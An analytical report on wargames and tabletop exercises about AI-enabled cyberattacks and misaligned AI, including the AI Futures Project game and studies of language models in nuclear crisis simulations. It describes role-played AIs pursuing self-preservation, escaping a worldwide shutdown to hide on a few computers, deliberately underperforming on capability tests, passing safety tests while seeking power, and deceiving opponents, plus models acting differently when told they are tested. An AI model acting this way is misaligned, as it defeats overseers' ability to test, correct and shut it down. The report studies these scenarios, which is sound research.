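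CSIS concluded that the government must protect the commercial software the military depends on, as well as the ports. The American team had too few tokens to defend all ten targets, so some gap was inevitable. But Red Kraken attacked logistics software in the second move and found it still undefended in the third. This repeated omission is better evidence of a blind spot than a single one would be, although it comes from one team playing once.

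Red Kraken also seems to have had unusually good information about its opponent. According to CSIS, it drew on the Americans' latest move when choosing its own and had a second agent to predict their next one. A real attacker would see some defences but not the whole allocation. If CSIS repeated the game with some American tokens hidden, it could learn how much of the agent's success came from adapting and how much from seeing the gaps in the defences.

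### NATO, finance ministries and AI companies

NATO's Cyber Coalition, a seven-day exercise held around the start of December 2026, tested the technical skills that tabletop exercises leave out. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that about 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 member states and five partner countries took part, most of them connecting remotely to a cyber range in Estonia. Each country defended a digital version of itself. A red team of NATO hackers tried to steal classified data, disable the energy grid and interfere with satellite communications.

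Ireland had more than 90 people in Dublin, including eighteen from the electricity company ESB, and lawyers to advise on working with other countries. It had two teams, each with a virtual power grid. Hackers disabled one grid for ten to fifteen minutes and never disabled the other. An Irish officer who took part said many other countries did worse. NATO could measure these results because the players had to repair systems instead of describing how they would.

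But Cyber Coalition doesn't use AI, one of its lead planners, Alan Sewell, told The Irish Times. The planners have security and ethical concerns about it. During the same week, a senior NATO official warned that the time between an attacker finding a flaw and exploiting it, which could once be years, might shrink to hours or even minutes. Recovering a grid in fifteen minutes is impressive against human hackers, but it doesn't show whether the Irish team could keep up with attacks arriving at that rate. The tabletop exercises do include attackers with AI, but unlike in Cyber Coalition, nobody works on a network.

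On 15 October 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed to hold tabletop exercises on attacks that use advanced AI. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* reports that, according to a Japanese official, the exercises would test existing procedures and governments would revise their manuals accordingly. There are no findings yet. TecnoAndroid's *G7, esercitazioni anti cyberattacchi per le banche nell’era IA* reports that the dates and the private participants had not yet been announced.

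The most important choice may be whom to invite. TecnoAndroid cites International Monetary Fund research on the risk that a flaw in shared software, or at a shared supplier, exposes many banks at once. If only ministries and central banks took part, they would have to guess how quickly a cloud provider could restore service, as RAND's players had to guess what robot manufacturers could do.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, communications or power, according to *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, a Tom's Hardware article based on Axios reporting. OpenAI said it doesn't regard its scenarios as inevitable. The companies have not published results, so governments can't learn from anything that went wrong.

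Sean Lawson, a long-time critic of predictions of cyber catastrophe, responded sharply to news of these rehearsals in *The Day After 2* (2026). He argues that the debate about cybersecurity has followed the same pattern for thirty years: experts imagine a disaster, journalists report the scenario as evidence of the threat, and the fact that serious people are worried becomes another reason to worry.

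His objection applies to any claim that these exercises show how likely an attack is. The European officials discussed FlowGPT's misuse because the organisers told them about it. Using 119 players rather than one doesn't make an AI-generated virus more probable. Evidence of likelihood has to come from other work, such as the tests by Sperisen and colleagues. The objection is much weaker against findings about procedure, such as a government's lack of an agreed threshold for a cyber crisis, because these hold whether or not the attack ever happens.

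### Is a person with AI easier to play?

Role-playing a criminal who uses AI should be easier than role-playing an AI system that acts alone, because the criminal's aims are familiar and designers can consult police officers who have interviewed extortionists. It is also closer to the human conflicts on which Green tested role-play.

The exercises provide almost no direct evidence, though, because hardly any of them had a person choosing the moves of an attacker with AI:

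| Exercise | Attacker | What chose its moves | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT | Criminals | A script | The script stated what AI let them do |
| Viral Uplift | States and non-state groups | A script | The script stated that AI had generated the virus |
| Societal Warfare | China | A script | AI was a source of unrest and a target |
| Red Kraken | China | An AI agent | The agent planned the campaign |
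| Cyber Coalition | An unnamed enemy | Human hackers | None |

A human player would still have difficulty judging how AI tools might change an attacker's choices. Someone who has spent a career investigating ransomware knows that a gang picks its victims carefully, partly because each one takes work. If the gang is given AI, that player may choose the same kind of victim and just expect to succeed more often. But a gang whose AI agents do most of the work might instead attack every company that uses a certain program.

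A rule can give the player some of the AI capability they lack. The designer could let the player attack fifty companies per turn and base the chance of success on tests of current AI agents. The player would decide whom to attack, what to demand and when to settle, and the rule would determine how much the AI could do. For an AI acting alone, the designer would also have to invent its aims, because tests of its hacking ability would not reveal them.

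Easier access to skills may also change who attacks. If novices can carry out operations that used to require years of training, a role based on current professional gangs will leave out many future attackers. Some may have no demands to negotiate over, like the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise. Because they would still be people, a player could probably imitate them if the designers thought to include them.

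Making the attacker human helps an exercise less as that person hands more decisions to the AI. Suppose a gang tells its AI agents to extort money from one hospital, and the agents spread to the hospital's suppliers because that increases the pressure. A player can convincingly portray the gang's greed and its alarm when the police close in, but neither determines what the agents do next. Threats and bargains work only if the gang can still stop the attack. A facilitator could test whether the defenders have noticed this by letting them reach a deal with the gang and then rolling a die to decide whether the agents obey the gang's order to stop.

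## The AI Futures Project's exercise: a person plays the misaligned AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player acts as the AI. Dice determine the AI's goals, and the player then decides what it does, sometimes against the interests of everyone else in the room. AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

The project is best known for its forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes month by month how a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, until its systems surpass people at every task by the end of 2027. The forecast drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The project kept running the exercise after publishing the scenario, and other groups have adopted it.

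### How the game runs

In the version the organisers described in 2025, the game opens in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The organisers started there because they had little confidence in predictions about later months. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from Communauté montréalaise pour la sûreté, l’éthique et la gouvernance de l’IA, describes a newer version that opens in January 2028 with an AI that can work like a remote employee.

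The roles in the Montreal version are the US government, the leading AI company's management and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, adjudicates contested moves and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents one to three months, and the session lasts three to four hours. The details vary by group. Parzival's *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise* drew 18 people in Munich, where the plan was to play a month every ten minutes.

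AI progress follows the organisers' timetable, although players in some games have managed to pause it. When a government in the game runs out of time, it is mostly because of this timetable. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered it plausible that progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in their scenario. At a fifth of the speed, the progress made in a three-month turn would take fifteen months, and a government could pass a law and hire inspectors before the AI improved much.

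Rolling dice to set the AI's aims partly solves the problem of briefing someone for a role nobody has held, because the designers don't have to commit to one guess about what an advanced AI would want. In one version, the player draws from a range that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Intelligence Rising also uses dice to decide whether an AI is safe, but that roll ends the game. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the roll comes near the start, and the player has to act on the result for several hours while the others try to work out what it was.

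As in Intelligence Rising, the organisers choose the odds, so how the human players behave is more informative than how often games end badly.

### Adler in the AI's seat

The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in one session and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The players acting as the US President and the President's chief of staff sat opposite him, and one man on his left represented everyone working on AI safety. A facilitator from the AI Futures Project ran the game, and players drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security.

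Adler's dice roll went badly for the humans. His AI was not evil, but it was to preserve itself if that conflicted with doing right by humanity.

That short instruction leaves a lot to the player. It doesn't settle whether an AI with a thousand copies would regard the loss of one as death or as a minor inconvenience. An AI that cared only about at least one copy surviving could let the defenders shut down most of its servers, while one that cared about each copy would have to fight for all of them. The instruction also leaves open how big a risk the AI would take to avoid a small chance of shutdown. A human player will probably answer these questions from a human idea of survival.

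Adler acknowledged that he was not a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. The gap widened during the game because his character became more capable every round. His early moves are therefore better evidence than his late ones. By the last rounds, the person playing the AI can hardly devise a plan as good as the AI's would be, so the facilitator has to decide how much better the AI would have done than the stated plan.

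### Two games at The Curve

In *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024), blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes playing an earlier version of the exercise. Two groups played it at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. He began as OpenAI, acting as he thought its chief executive Sam Altman would. Altman then lost a power struggle over the combined US AI project because of a die roll, and Mowshowitz ended up playing Elon Musk.

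After the exercise, Mowshowitz thought people would hand decisions over to AIs even more readily than he had supposed. The AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned and didn't need to manipulate anyone, because each team expected to lose if it held back while its rivals delegated. His team once tried to warn the President about alignment, but the woman playing Donald Trump was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond.

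The exercise is fairly good evidence about how competition affects people, since any team could have refused to delegate. It is weaker evidence about real companies. Mowshowitz paid little attention to alignment because he thought his character wouldn't, and the fast timetable made any delay a serious setback. A company could still check how much it depends on its best model by listing the decisions it could no longer make if it had to withdraw that model tomorrow.

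His game ended well, but he credited the dice, which had produced an AI that followed true morality. Near the end, the players had agreed to a pause that he considered too loose to work. He believed that a misaligned AI would have prevented a stricter pause, and that the game would then have ended badly. The humans could therefore have acted the same way in a victory and in a catastrophe, so the endings of games would be a poor guide to how well the humans defended themselves.

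### The servers go off and the players still lose

The players in one Washington, D.C. session included well-known AI thinkers and people with senior government experience. One player wrote about a year later that the AI went rogue so openly that nobody could miss the warning. The players responded by shutting AI down internationally, unplugging all the servers.

Locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI had escaped and was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, the players concluded that they had lost. Most agreed that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to expand its power, perhaps by deceiving people, breaking into computers, or doing something the players would never think of.

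They played only as far as an AI surviving on a handful of machines, and the defeat itself was a judgement made in a discussion. For that judgement to be right, the AI would have to run well enough on those machines, obtain more computing power without anyone noticing, and keep ahead of people who knew that it might exist and were looking for it. In a similar case in *AI 2027*, the company's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself, but how well it would then pursue its aims remains "unknown and in doubt". The AI in the Washington game was much more capable than Agent-2, but it had also lost the world's data centres, and large purchases of computing power would attract attention in a world that had just banned AI.

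People can reasonably worry that the AI would do something unimaginable, but a facilitator cannot adjudicate a move that nobody can describe. Players who accept that worry as an argument will conclude that the AI wins no matter how few computers it has left.

A government would care more about the months that the shutdown took, because an AI can hide better if it has months rather than hours. But a turn in this exercise usually represents a month or more, so a shutdown can easily take months of game time just because it takes two turns. To find out what would take up the time in a real shutdown, organisers could play the first 48 hours in much shorter turns, with cloud providers and foreign governments taking part.

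The participant also pointed out that by shutting everything down, the players had disabled every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. The players' plans in Robot Insurgency contained the same conflict. Leaving other AIs running only helps if they are trustworthy, and the Washington players had just had good reason to doubt that. The participant was uneasy about this too, and asked whether beating a rogue superintelligence would mean racing to hand power to other AI systems.

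A follow-up game could begin where this one stopped. One person would play the hidden AI with a fixed amount of computing power, and the others would play the agencies and companies hunting for it. The game would last perhaps twenty turns, each covering a week. If the AI won only when the facilitator let it acquire computers unnoticed, the defenders would know which purchases and network traffic to watch.

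### Pauses that worked and pauses that failed

Another participant played two variants in which the organisers changed who was worried about AI. In a game resembling what the project calls "Plan A", the US executive was unusually competent and alarmed, and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", China was the competent and alarmed government instead, and considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other players in that game behaved as they expected the real actors to.

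| Game | What the humans did | Ending | Main reason, according to a player |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Curve, Mowshowitz's group | Delegated to AIs, then agreed a loose pause | Good | The dice made the AIs aligned |
| Washington | Shut down AI worldwide after it went rogue | The players judged that they had lost | An AI survived on a few computers |
| "Plan A" variant | Paused AI under American leadership | The humans won easily | The pause succeeded |
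| "Optimal China" | China sought a pause without American support | The AIs won easily | China had little leverage over the United States |

In the "Plan A" game, the United States proposed the deal. China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", China had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk of an AI takeover. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played that game more boldly, though it had little time because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

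The games suggest that a pause helps more if it comes before an AI has escaped, and if the country with the most computing power wants it. Both ideas are plausible without any game, and four games can't confirm them, particularly as the players and the AI's aims probably differed each time. Changing one actor and running the exercise again, as the two variants did, is a good way to use it. With ten games of each kind and the same rules for the AI's aims, the comparison would begin to be informative.

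### What a live opponent adds

In Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise by Smith and colleagues, the AI agents were silent and followed a script, so players could neither bargain with them nor catch them in a lie. A person playing the AI can respond to what the other players do and keep secrets. Several incidents from the AI Futures games would have been hard to produce with a script.

In "Optimal China", the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment. The AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The tests mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which it would not have committed anyway, so it passed without having to cheat. A company could check whether its own tests have the same gap, though the participant thought there were hardly any good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic situations for them are difficult to build.

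The same AI put certain principles, such as human rights, first, followed by obedience to its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. Many companies have probably never asked who could do this during a dispute between their executives.

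In another game, the misaligned AIs surprised the organisers' side by refusing to build more capable successors, because they didn't expect to be able to control them. This clever reasoning makes negotiation possible, since humans and a misaligned AI might both want to slow down, for different reasons. A script that assumed every AI would improve itself as fast as possible would not have given players that chance.

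Defenders can also mistake a friendly AI for a hostile one. One player recounted a secondhand story about an exercise in which an American AI was aligned, but only the person playing it knew. Whenever its own side tried to measure its abilities, the AI announced that it was deliberately underperforming. This horrified the other players, who took it as a sign of misalignment. The AI's player later explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition. Real testers could face the same uncertainty, since a model might hide its abilities for good or bad reasons.

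The role-play is least convincing when it involves persuasion. The participant in "Optimal China" concluded that an AI could take over by persuasion quite early, and that beyond a certain point everyone with influence would need an AI adviser. Mowshowitz also found that the outcome depended heavily on when AIs became superhumanly persuasive. No player is superhumanly persuasive, so if the facilitator rules that an AI has won over the President, the person playing the President has to act persuaded. Players can therefore explore what follows once officials trust an AI, but not how easily officials would come to trust it. The "Optimal China" participant was also unsure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

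One player also cannot portray a very large number of AIs with different aims, although the AI player in "Optimal China" did have systems with different prompts come into conflict. A reader of the participant's account objected that the future would more likely contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. Someone who knew the game replied that five factions held about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so a few large factions were a reasonable approximation. That approximation is probably good enough for a contest between states, but it leaves out the main difficulty of an attack in which many small AIs coordinate without a leader.

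### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly everything public about these games comes from individual participants who chose to write about sessions they found striking. The organisers have given only a rough summary of the runs as a whole: most end with superintelligence, all include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. There seems to be no public count of the runs since *AI 2027* came out, and no public record of the dice rolls, the AI's aims and the moves in each game. Confidentiality also prevented the participant who described "Optimal China" from revealing who had played or in which role.

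Who plays may also affect the outcome. Mowshowitz had heard that the one game with players closer to national security was rather hopeful in important respects. This is hearsay about one session, but a systematic record would let researchers examine such differences.

Another difficulty is that the exercise and the forecast influenced each other. The early games informed *AI 2027*, which then supplied the timetable for later games, and the Montreal group recommends reading the scenario before playing. If players now re-create parts of it, that is hardly independent evidence for the forecast. The absence of a strategy from the games is weak evidence too. When a critic suggested strategies that the scenario had neglected, one of its creators agreed that they were plausible but noted that none had occurred in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

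The format itself may influence how a game ends, as an adaptation for a different purpose suggests. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a game that 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisation had first run the AI 2027 exercise unchanged, then rewritten it around farming and animal advocacy. The listed roles range from governments to meat producers and the media, and do not include an AI. The game still moved towards war between the United States and China, as an earlier run of the rewritten version had. A cunning AI opponent can't explain that ending, so the starting scenario, or what players expect of the two countries, is a likelier cause.

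Sentient Futures also published a fuller record of its game than exists for most of the original games, including the main events, the players' reflections and materials for running the game again. It warned that the game was only as good as the participants' ability to model their characters' perspectives. This limitation matters most for the person playing the AI.

### The organisers' case

Kokotajlo and colleagues say it is impossible to reliably predict how superhuman AI would turn out, and compare the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They still think it is worth trying, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. Working through a whole story brings up questions and connections that people miss when they consider each issue separately, and concrete predictions let others check later who was right.

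The game does not have to be accurate to provide the first of these benefits. The question of who controls a system prompt during a power struggle is worth asking even if no such struggle ever happens. The comparison with Taiwan is less persuasive for the AI player, because someone playing China's armed forces can study their doctrine, weapons and past exercises.

The team points out that one of its members wrote a scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted several developments, including chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. This is a reason to take that forecaster seriously, but it doesn't show that role-play improved the forecast. Showing that would require comparing predictions the team made before and after playing.

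The project has also looked for a developer to build an online version, according to *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame*. It hopes that millions of people will eventually play, with language models as the other characters so that no facilitator is needed. That would relieve a bottleneck that frustrated one player of the in-person game, where a busy facilitator has to rule quickly on every creative plan. Software could also save every roll and move. If the project published those records, researchers could count how often each defence held instead of relying on players' memories.

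## People and language models playing the same wargame

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person has to guess what an AI would do. Some evidence on how far to trust such guesses comes from studies in which people and language models played the same wargame, or models played every role. The models in these games play presidents, ministries and companies, but never an AI system with its own aims.

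### Experts and older models in a Taiwan crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts playing in 48 teams. Each team advised the US President on a fictional 2026 crisis in which an American carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

In the first of two moves, the teams chose a response and decided how far the crew could use a new AI-enabled weapon. Some teams were told that the weapon was accurate or the crew well trained, and others were told the opposite. The second move began after the President had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. China then either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in all, such as holding fire, cyber operations and calling up reserves.

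Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, received the same briefing in separate games. In each game, a single model wrote a discussion among six invented team members with backgrounds like the experts', then gave the team's choices. Each version of the experiment had 80 games.

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on only 9. GPT-3.5 was therefore closest to the experts by this count, but the count gives every action equal weight, and GPT-3.5 was also the model most likely to fire at Chinese vessels. "About as often" means only that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. With 48 human teams, they could easily have missed a difference on a rarely chosen action.

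The models were more warlike than the experts in some choices and less so in others. All three more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets, and after the accident all three more often expanded domestic arms production.

The briefing listed the President's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Surprisingly, including this list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and GPT-4 less likely to order the crew to hold fire, though GPT-4 became no more likely to choose any other option.

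In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed. This "farcical harmony" persisted even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath had no significant effect on the choices. The lack of disagreement is a serious fault in an exercise about institutions. A Cabinet simulated by one of these models would probably agree at once, without the delay seen in RAND's European sessions, where officials debated whether they faced a national crisis at all.

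### Students and newer models

All three models are now several generations old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students on American MBA programmes. The students had played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options. The table shows how often each model picked the same action as the students.

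| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. So four of the models did clearly better than chance in the first round, and none did in the second.

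Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops, but the difference in procedure is a simpler explanation. The students learned and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas under the published prompt, a model gives every country's choices for both rounds in a single answer. If the models never saw the first round's results, they could hardly have responded to them as the students did.

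A single group of students played each country, so it is also unclear how often two human groups would agree. Two groups playing Japan might agree only half the time, in which case Gemini's 54 per cent would be about what another group of students would score. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams facing the same crisis, so they could compare a model with the range of human choices.

The models' explanations were more uniform than their choices. All six mostly cited stability, cooperation and reducing risk as reasons for their actions, even though they chose more severe actions in the second round. Their stated reasoning seldom covered how to weaken an opponent. An organiser who wants a model to play an attacker would have to check that it will act like one.

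Comparisons in simpler games are also mixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models resemble people on average but become more deterministic as they get more capable. A hundred runs of a strong model may therefore produce fewer different plans than a hundred people would. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* reports that the best models can show deeper strategic behaviour than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

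### How a model-played exercise runs

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, released Snow Globe, free software in which language models can do every job in a text-based exercise. Players are not restricted to a menu and can propose anything they can describe. A turn goes as follows:

1. The software sends each player the story so far and, if the organiser wants one, a persona such as "lawyer" or "data scientist". Players with secrets can receive different versions of the story.
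2. Each player answers the question of what it does in response. If several players form a team, a designated leader combines their answers into one.
3. A model called the control, which acts as facilitator, receives all the plans and writes an account of what happens over the next month, or whatever period a turn covers.
4. The software adds this account to the story, and the next turn begins.

Adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" made the control invent events that no player had ordered, such as riots. Its most common faults were repeating itself and crediting players with plans they had never made. In an exercise on a rogue AI agent, for example, it might report that the minister had shut down a data centre when she had only asked about it. A person can play any role through a web page, so a human facilitator could catch such errors, or human defenders could face an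 attacker played by a model.

The obvious advantage of using language models is speed. A small group of people needs twenty minutes or more for HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise on responding to an AI incident, while Snow Globe finished it in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card. One of the models Snow Globe uses is small enough to run on a gaming laptop, which helps when organisers aren't allowed to send a scenario to an outside company.

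An organiser could run a wargame 200 times in an afternoon with language models, which would take years with ministers. Hogan and Brennen ran a border dispute between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. Two doves went to war once, a dove and a hawk four times, and two hawks 14 times. The difference between one war and four could easily be luck, but the higher count for two hawks is very unlikely to be. Still, 14 wars in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 46 to 88 per cent. If 200 runs gave the same proportion, the range would narrow to roughly 63 to 76 per cent.

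Hogan and Brennen present the result as evidence that personas matter, contrary to Lamparth and colleagues' finding. An important difference between the experiments is that the hawks were told to pursue their aim even if it meant starting a war, which is closer to an order than to a personality. Models may follow a stated goal well even if they are poor at portraying a temperament.

Running a wargame more times with the same model measures that model's behavior more precisely, but the model may still be a poor guide to how anyone else would behave. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Detecting the bias requires comparing the model with something else, such as another model or human players.

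### Nuclear crises with a model on each side

The best-known recent study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

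On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then declared an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had declared. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

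The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated a lower-level action.

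#### Deception

When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had declared 84 per cent of the time. Once it moved to nuclear levels, it went further than it had declared in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust in order to exploit it, and stresses that nobody had instructed the models to deceive.

However, the design invited deception by asking for a declaration and an action separately. The description of the rules is inconsistent about what a false declaration could achieve. In one passage, declarations are a way to influence the opponent before it acts, but according to a more detailed one, neither side saw the other's declaration until both had moved. Under the second version, Claude could not have misled anyone about the current turn and could only have affected what the opponent expected later.

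#### Misjudging the opponent

The models reasoned at length about each other and often predicted well, but their predictions failed badly when an opponent changed its habits. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end, when its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini remarked that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted another threat for the turn on which GPT-5.2 struck.

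Anyone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have made Gemini's mistake. Designers could make the same mistake if they brief a person to play "a cautious AI" because a model behaved cautiously in an earlier test. The deadlines may not have caused the change in GPT-5.2's behavior, though. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the games with deadlines also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges.

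### Did the models escalate, or did the game?

Payne's results fit an earlier experiment by Rivera and colleagues. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models each controlled eight simulated nations in a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions, and all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons.

One explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the published literature on nuclear strategy is largely about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the public texts that models are trained on.

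League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same escalation in their own game between two nuclear-armed states. Instead, the models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side was also given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson therefore suspect that the structure of a game affects whether models escalate. Unlike in Payne's game, their players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. However, they ran each version only a few times.

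Payne's scoring gives their suspicion some support. On each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead ended the game. A player who conceded therefore lost ground almost automatically. Human players might also have escalated under this rule, and without a human comparison group nobody can tell how much of the 95 per cent is specific to language models.

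But the rules can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

League and Dawson propose to distinguish between the explanations by using one model and one scenario, and varying only whether players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. The experiment would be much more useful if even a dozen human teams also played each of the four versions, because it would show whether an assigned goal has the same effect on people.

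### Wording, tests and imitation

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played only by models as wargames. In their view, wargames are for studying human judgement, while model-only games produce data about models. They would rather have models write scenarios, help facilitators and suggest what an adversary might do. League and Dawson reply that governments will increasingly make decisions with AI's help, so how models decide is worth studying in its own right.

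The objection is even weaker when the attacker in the exercise is an AI system, because the organiser then wants data about models. However, the data may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The prompts used 32 forecasts, which differed in factors such as the chance of victory and the number of civilian victims. Half of the 12,800 trials began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding this sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for every model.

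The sentence also changed which factor most affected the ratings. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian victims mattered most for 12 when it was included. The main reason was that the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian victims showed no clear overall increase.

The experiment shows what happens when someone tells a model about a test, but not how often models suspect one unprompted. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual in an exercise because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks the exercise is a harmless story. Human players also know they are in a game, but organisers can ask them afterwards how that affected their play and have more reason to believe their answers than a model's.

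Even the language of the prompt may matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether associations with particular languages can make a model more restrained, and notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English. Model play can still be useful despite this sensitivity, because an organiser can write the attacker's instructions in ten ways and keep only the findings that hold for all ten. This is far easier to do with a model than with a human player.

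A model may also be repeating a story from its training data instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened before. Payne's game carried a similar risk because the briefing described one leader as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures. When Gemini played that leader and praised its own unpredictability, it was partly following the briefing. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role.

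If the attacker is a rogue AI, the stories would include decades of novels and films. If the model hid a copy of itself in a power station, the organiser would want to know whether it did so because the scenario made that a good move or just because the plot was familiar. League and Dawson suggest testing for this by starting from real history and changing it step by step until the model departs from the record. A designer could do much the same with a famous film. Human players have seen the films too, so they need the same check.

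It is still unclear whether behavior in a wargame predicts behavior outside it. One result is encouraging for the human players. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a preregistered laboratory study in which people led teams of AI agents and also teams of people, and their performance with the two kinds of team correlated strongly, at 0.81. Perhaps defenders who cope well with an attacker played by a model would also cope well with a human one. None of these wargames provides a similar result for the models. Finding out whether a model that breaks its word as a fictional premier would also do so on a real network requires testing models that have access to real tools.

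### From playing a president to attacking

People's expectations about models can be wrong. A list of priorities ending in "avoid escalation" made one model shoot more. League and Dawson expected a nuclear war and didn't get one, and a model that looked harmless in one set of games became dangerous in another. Someone playing an AI from intuition, or from experience with a chatbot, could make similar mistakes.

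An AI attacker would not necessarily behave like the models in these games. Payne's models pursued territory and prestige because their briefings gave them a state to lead. They could not copy themselves, had no reason to avoid being switched off, and faced one opponent at a time with a fixed list of moves. An AI attacker would have different aims and means, and might never issue a threat. The results therefore do not justify scripting a rogue AI as reckless, based on the 95 per cent figure, or as mild, based on the students' cooperative-sounding models.

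An experiment could help show how far findings from games about governments apply to AI attackers, without giving a model any tools. Organisers would write one crisis scenario and change only the attacker's role: a foreign government, a criminal gang, or an AI system that has copied itself and is trying to keep running. Models and human experts would each play all three roles. If a model's choices barely changed with the role, the findings about governments would be more relevant to AI attackers than they now seem.

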